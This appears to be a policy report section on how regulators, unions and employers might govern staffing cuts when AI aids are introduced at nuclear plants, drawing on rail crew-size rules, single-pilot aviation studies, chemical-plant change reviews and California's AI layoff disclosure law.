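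The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, issued its Crew Size Rule in April 2024. The rule normally requires two crew members on board each train, with several exceptions. Smaller railroads that had already used one-person crews for two years can continue if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety measures. They can also start new one-person operations if the trains carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval, as does any railroad that wants to start moving hazardous materials with one person. To get approval, they must submit a risk assessment, which the public can comment on for 60 days, and show that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. Approved railroads must report safety data every year.

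Several railroads and their trade associations sued to challenge the rule. The court upheld it on 11 August 2026 by two votes to one, and the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, a rail union, praised the Trump administration for defending it. The rule is therefore in force, although the Association of American Railroads wants the Department of Transportation to repeal it.

The evidence for the rule is thin. The FRA had no figures showing that one-person crews have more accidents, and in 2019 it had concluded that its accident data did not show them to be less safe. In 2024, it relied on research into the mental demands of the job, the growing length of trains, and a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. But most trains had two-person crews in those years, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of crew size. The dissenting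 judge also objected that the FRA had not linked these accidents to crew size.

The agency also relied on first-hand accounts. One former engineer described how his train's horn and bell failed with a small child on the track, and the conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and warned the child away. Such accounts show that a second person can save a life, but not how often this happens. The court decided that the FRA could act without accident statistics, because major rail accidents are rare and waiting for enough of them would defeat the purpose of the rule. It did not decide whether two people are safer than one.

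The FRA's analysis of automatic braking is more useful to a nuclear plant. Railroads have installed Positive Train Control, a system that stops a train before certain collisions and derailments. The FRA compared the system with the conductor's job and found eight safety functions that the system does not perform. It also noted that the system sometimes breaks down. A plant that wants an AI aid to replace an operator could make the same comparison, including the tasks the operator does only when the aid is out of service.

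A legal minimum crew size protects both jobs and safety, and an inspector can enforce it by counting people. But it protects only the posts it covers, so a railroad that keeps two people on every train can still cut its track inspectors.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody could currently show that it would be.

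A second pilot notices when the first becomes ill, which took 90 seconds on average in a simulation. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect illness as accurately, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. A sleeping pilot is also a poor reserve, because people may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, realise what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

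The lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulator scenario, a pilot chose the wrong airport for an emergency diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned to the cockpit. Rutten and colleagues expect software to be able to check some predictable tasks, but not every decision.

Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just had to cut a rest period short, although few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake when the fire started. The manufacturers also had not given the researchers details of their planned systems. The study therefore shows that the case for one pilot is incomplete, but it does not rule out a future cockpit that makes the arrangement safe. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) goes further and argues that automation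 cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, which is a reason to look for independent evidence, and the study mostly supports its position for current technology.

EASA now plans to develop and test the new cockpit technology in flights with two pilots before considering smaller crews. A nuclear plant could similarly use an AI aid with its full crew for several years and record any problems caught by the crew member whose position might be cut.

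When accident data are scarce, staffing decisions depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. European manufacturers had to show that one pilot would be as safe as two, and they lacked the evidence, so the second pilot stayed. In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration dropped its first proposed rule on train crew size in 2019, citing a lack of evidence. The present rule puts the burden of proof on the largest railroads but lets many small ones operate with one-person crews after giving notice.

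### Reviewing job cuts at chemical plants

Chemical plants must formally assess the safety of a change before making it, a duty called management of change. In the United States, the process safety rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies this duty to changes in process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but does not list staffing.

In March 2005, explosions and a fire at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates such accidents, blamed poorly managed mergers, reorganisation and budget cuts for increasing the risk. According to CSB (2013), the board asked OSHA in 2007 to require a safety review of mergers, budget cuts and changes in staffing levels or experience that might affect process safety. In 2013, the board rated OSHA's response unacceptable.

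OSHA issued a memorandum to its regional offices instead of changing the rule. The memorandum, *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), explained how the existing duty applies to changes in staffing and organisation, but added no new types of change to the list. In *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, gives staffing levels, staff experience and budget revisions as examples of changes that may require a review. The guide's author guessed that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers had read the memorandum.

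This could let a company avoid a review. Suppose a company removes one of the two people who watch a reactor vessel but keeps the same equipment and written procedures. It could argue that nothing on OSHA's list has changed, although the remaining person now has twice as much to watch.

Contra Costa County in California, which has several oil refineries, requires a site to complete a review before permanently changing staffing in operations, maintenance, safety or emergency response (Contra Costa Health, *Management of Organizational Changes*, 2024). The site must consult employees and their representatives. Any staffing change that lasts more than 90 days counts as permanent, so a company probably couldn't avoid the review by leaving a retired operator's post empty. Contra Costa Health also lists new technology among the causes of organisational change that can unintentionally erode safety.

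The EU's Seveso III directive of 2012 requires sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to have a safety management system. The system must cover organisation and personnel, as well as changes to installations, processes and storage. The part on changes does not mention job cuts, so a regulator would have to rely mainly on the company's duties on organisation. Each member state enforces the directive through its own law.

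Britain wrote the same requirements into its Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. In England, the Environment Agency enforces them jointly with either the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) or the Office for Nuclear Regulation, according to the government's *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*. HSE guidance explicitly covers staffing. HSE reports that companies often analyse organisational changes less thoroughly than changes to equipment, sometimes with fatal results, and cites a 1992 fire that killed five people at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Yorkshire. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* adds that an organisation that appears static can also change, for example as its workforce ages.

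British companies still mismanage organisational change at major-hazard sites. Cogent Skills, a skills body for the science industries, lists staff reductions and new systems among the failings. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020) covers cases where a company reviews a new technology but not its effect on the organisation, a problem that AI makes common. For example, moving specialists away from a site makes it harder for operators to ask them for help, even if the specialists keep their jobs.

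Accident investigations provide good evidence that cutting staff without a review can be dangerous, but there is much less evidence on how many accidents management-of-change reviews prevent. The company usually carries out the review itself, often after managers have already promised the savings. A regulator can check that the company did a review, but needs time and expertise to judge its quality. These reviews also do little for workers' incomes, since a company that shows a cut to be safe may go ahead with it.

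### Disclosing layoffs caused by AI

The federal WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice before a mass layoff or plant closure. Several states have similar laws, and some states now ask employers whether AI caused the job cuts.

California's governor signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures*, the law applies when AI or other automation replaces jobs and is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, relocation or closure. The employer must disclose how many layoffs the automation caused, which occupations and workplaces they affect, which tasks it will automate and the type of technology it will use. The state will publish summaries of the notices. An employer that fails to give proper notice may owe back pay to workers, plus a penalty of up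 to $500 a day.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, gives July 2027, but that is when a companion law on AI and dismissals takes effect. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, SB 951 leaves the old thresholds unchanged. A mass layoff still means at least 50 people, at a site that has employed at least 75 in the past year.

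New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025. Giella reports that no employer had cited AI in one a year later. In October 2026, Connecticut began requiring layoff notices to address AI. In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). Rep. Steven Horsford's office announced a House version in June 2026 (*Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

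New York's count of zero is hard to believe. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which tracks job cuts, found that U.S. employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total. Some of those companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since automation sounds better to investors than falling sales. But companies have a reason not to cite AI in an official notice, because doing so may bring bad publicity and questions from the state. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox will be only a formality without clear guidance on what counts.

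Disclosure gives workers time to look for another job and shows governments where to offer help. It does not preserve any jobs, and it does almost nothing for safety. A California notice goes to the workers, the state employment department, the local workforce board and certain local officials. The law does not require the employer to send it to a safety regulator or to say whether the workers had safety duties. Adding both requirements would cost little, but the notice would still come too late to influence most decisions.

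### Consultation and bargaining

Workers often know things that aren't in any procedure, such as which valve sticks in cold weather. Consulting them can improve the safety review and give them some influence over their jobs. British employers must consult union safety representatives about the safety effects of new technology. OSHA's process safety rule requires companies to consult employees on hazard analyses. Under both rules, the company still makes the decision.

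Workers have more power when they can bargain collectively. US employers with a union must generally negotiate over the effects of a layoff, such as severance pay and transfers, and the National Labor Relations Board can act against those that refuse. Whether they must also negotiate over the decision to automate depends on the circumstances and the contract. Federal labour law does not give supervisors these rights, although they may be best placed to judge a staffing cut at a nuclear plant.

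Unions have won stronger protection in some industries. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in 2025 that bars fully automated port equipment. A rail union also joined a court case to defend the Crew Size Rule, and the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored the state's new laws on AI at work.

Unions such as the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers in the United States and Prospect in Britain also represent many nuclear workers. But there seems to be no published agreement between a nuclear company and a union on staffing after AI is introduced. Such an agreement could give the union access to the simulator results and a seat on the team that reviews the change.

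Collective bargaining protects incomes better than it protects safety. A company might promise no layoffs and reduce staff through retirement, and a union could reasonably accept because every current member keeps their job. But the plant would lose its most experienced people first, and people in the town who might have been hired later have no say in the negotiations.

### Retraining, redeployment and a cut that can be reversed

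Retraining is meant to restore workers' incomes, but US evaluations of training for laid-off workers have found mixed results. A licensed operator may struggle to find an equally well-paid job nearby, whatever training she takes. The plant also loses her knowledge unless her new job is there.

Redeployment within the plant can protect both income and safety. An operator whose post disappears could review condition reports without the AI, help test the tools or train newcomers. But she will gradually stop being a useful reserve for the control room unless she keeps working shifts and practising in the simulator. The company also saves much less money, so it may want to redeploy people only until they retire.

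In a phased reduction, the plant first uses the AI aid with the full crew. It then moves the extra person out of the control room but keeps them on site, and removes the post only after an agreed period. The plant decides in advance what would make it restore the post, such as a missed fault on safety equipment or a crew that takes too long in a simulator exercise. No regulator requires this sequence as a general rule, but it could be a condition of a licence or a union contract. EASA's plan to prove new technology with two pilots follows similar reasoning.

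A trial without dangerous errors provides little evidence about how often rare ones occur. If an aid makes a dangerous misdiagnosis once every ten years on average, a two-year trial has about an 82% chance of containing none. Even if the aid averaged one a year, that chance would be about 14%. The plant therefore also needs to test its crews on deliberately introduced failures, as described earlier.

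The right to reverse a staffing cut is useful only if qualified operators are available to return. Training a new reactor operator takes about two years. If covering every shift at one post takes five people and the plant has kept only two of them licensed and in practice, it can fill the post on about 40% of shifts. Keeping all five during a two-year trial would cost $1.5 million, at the $150,000 per person per year assumed earlier. The company should count this as part of the price of the AI aid.

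### A named person for safety decisions

Some proposals would require a named person to answer for each decision that an AI influences. California has done this in part for dismissals. Under SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the decision from the underlying information, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. If the person can't corroborate it, the employer can't use the system's output. This protects workers from unfair dismissal by software, but doesn't apply to decisions about whether a pump is safe to run.

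A similar rule for safety decisions would be useful if the person signing off had to examine the original evidence. Requiring only a signature would probably achieve little, and could do harm by letting managers blame an operator who had only 30 seconds to check an AI's advice.

A more promising policy is to name the executive who approves a job cut. That person has weeks to examine the evidence and has the authority to spend money or stop the change. The failings Cogent Skills lists at British sites include a lack of board accountability for process safety and senior leaders who don't hear bad news from technical staff. The named executive should therefore have to record any objections from the people doing the work and explain why the cut is still safe. A regulator could then question the executive, preferably before any accident but also after one.

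### The case for replacing people

Nuclear companies say that AI will fill vacancies rather than take jobs, because they cannot find enough skilled workers. If this is true, it largely resolves the concern that workers will lose income. Three engineers with an AI aid may also be safer than three overworked engineers without one, and a policy that blocked the aid would not relieve the shortage.

An empty post weakens safety just as much whether the last person retired or lost their job. The company should check whether the smaller team can do all its work, and postpone some of that work if it can't. It should also keep training newcomers, because a plant that stops hiring when it has an AI aid will face a worse labour shortage in ten years.

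Fixed crews also cost money. In the rail case, the companies argued that the FRA had ignored the wages they would save with one-person crews. The court rejected this argument, partly because the FRA might still approve such crews, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* maintains that one-person crews have operated safely and that no substantial data support the requirement. The group's affiliated foundation supported the railroads in court.

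The cost argument is stronger for small reactors than for large plants. A fixed crew could make a one-megawatt reactor unaffordable, as calculated earlier, but a large plant can easily pay for one more person if that person prevents even one long shutdown. For airlines, Rutten and colleagues expected no savings from letting a pilot fly alone unless regulators also changed the limits on working hours. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment and training.

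Critics add that fixed crew sizes may keep people doing tasks that machines do better, such as watching a gauge for hours. This is a good reason to automate those tasks but a weaker one to remove the person, because most crew rules set the number of people and let the company change much of their work. A second operator freed from routine readings could check the AI's diagnosis using other instruments.

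The safety argument for having fewer workers on site is that fewer people are exposed to hazards. Many of those who died at Texas City were contractors in or near temporary trailers beside the unit. They were not needed to start it up, and moving them elsewhere would have saved lives. At a nuclear plant, using a robot to inspect a radioactive area spares a worker the radiation dose.

However, having fewer people on site reduces expected harm only if it doesn't make an accident too much more likely. Suppose an accident would endanger 20 workers, and the plant removes two of them. The expected number of people harmed falls as long as the chance of an accident rises by less than about 11%. If the same accident would also endanger 1,000 residents, a rise of only 0.2% cancels the benefit. In the Lac-Mégantic train disaster, the people who died were in the town. A company can often protect workers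 without making an accident more likely by having them do the same jobs away from the hazard.

### A plant drops one shift post

Suppose a US plant with one reactor has five licensed operators on each shift, one more than the NRC's staffing table requires. The fifth keeps the logs, searches old records and takes the first look at faults. The plant's owner buys an AI tool for these tasks and wants to cut the position. Five people hold it across the shifts. Three will soon retire, and two would be laid off. The table in this section shows what each policy would require if it applied to the plant.

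| Policy | What the plant would have to do | What would remain unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| NRC minimum crew | Keep four licensed operators, and check whether its emergency plan or safety analysis relies on the fifth | The fifth post, if neither does |
| Rail-style approval for any cut to the present crew | Show that four operators with the aid are as safe as five, then report results each year | The five jobs, once it has shown this |
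| OSHA's process safety rule | Review the aid if it changes the plant's technology or procedures | The post, if the company treats the cut as a separate matter |
| Contra Costa's staffing review | Assess the cut and consult staff before making it | The jobs, and safety if the assessment is poor |
| California's layoff disclosure | Nothing, because two layoffs are far below the threshold of 50 | Both jobs and safety |
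| Bargaining over effects | Negotiate severance or transfers with the union | The three posts that end through retirement, and safety unless the contract covers it |
| Retraining or redeployment | Help the two operators into other work | The shift post and the local jobs |
| Phased, reversible cut | Keep all five people during the trial, and restore the post if an agreed limit is passed | Rare errors that neither the trial nor the simulator reveals |
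| Named executive | Have one person approve the cut and answer objections | Safety, if that person lacks time or independence |

Britain's Licence Condition 36 would work much like the Contra Costa review and would also cover the engineers who support the crew.

Current US rules would require little of this plant. If neither its emergency plan nor its safety analysis relies on the fifth operator, the plant could drop the post without asking the NRC to change the minimum crew. It could also remove nine shift posts at once, about 46 jobs at 5.15 people per post, and stay below California's threshold for a mass layoff.

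Reviewing staffing at the first retirement and then cutting posts in phases would protect safety best. The reviewers would list what the fifth operator does during an accident and when the AI aid is out of service. If they find that this operator is the only person free to check a diagnosis against the plant's own instruments, the plant could keep the post and change its duties, or show in the simulator that someone else can make the check in time.

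If the four operators pass every test, the plant may reasonably drop the post, but it would have to repeat the review whenever the vendor updates the aid. A union could win severance pay or new jobs for the two people facing layoff. The town would still have five fewer well-paid jobs, and nothing in the table would require the company to replace those jobs.
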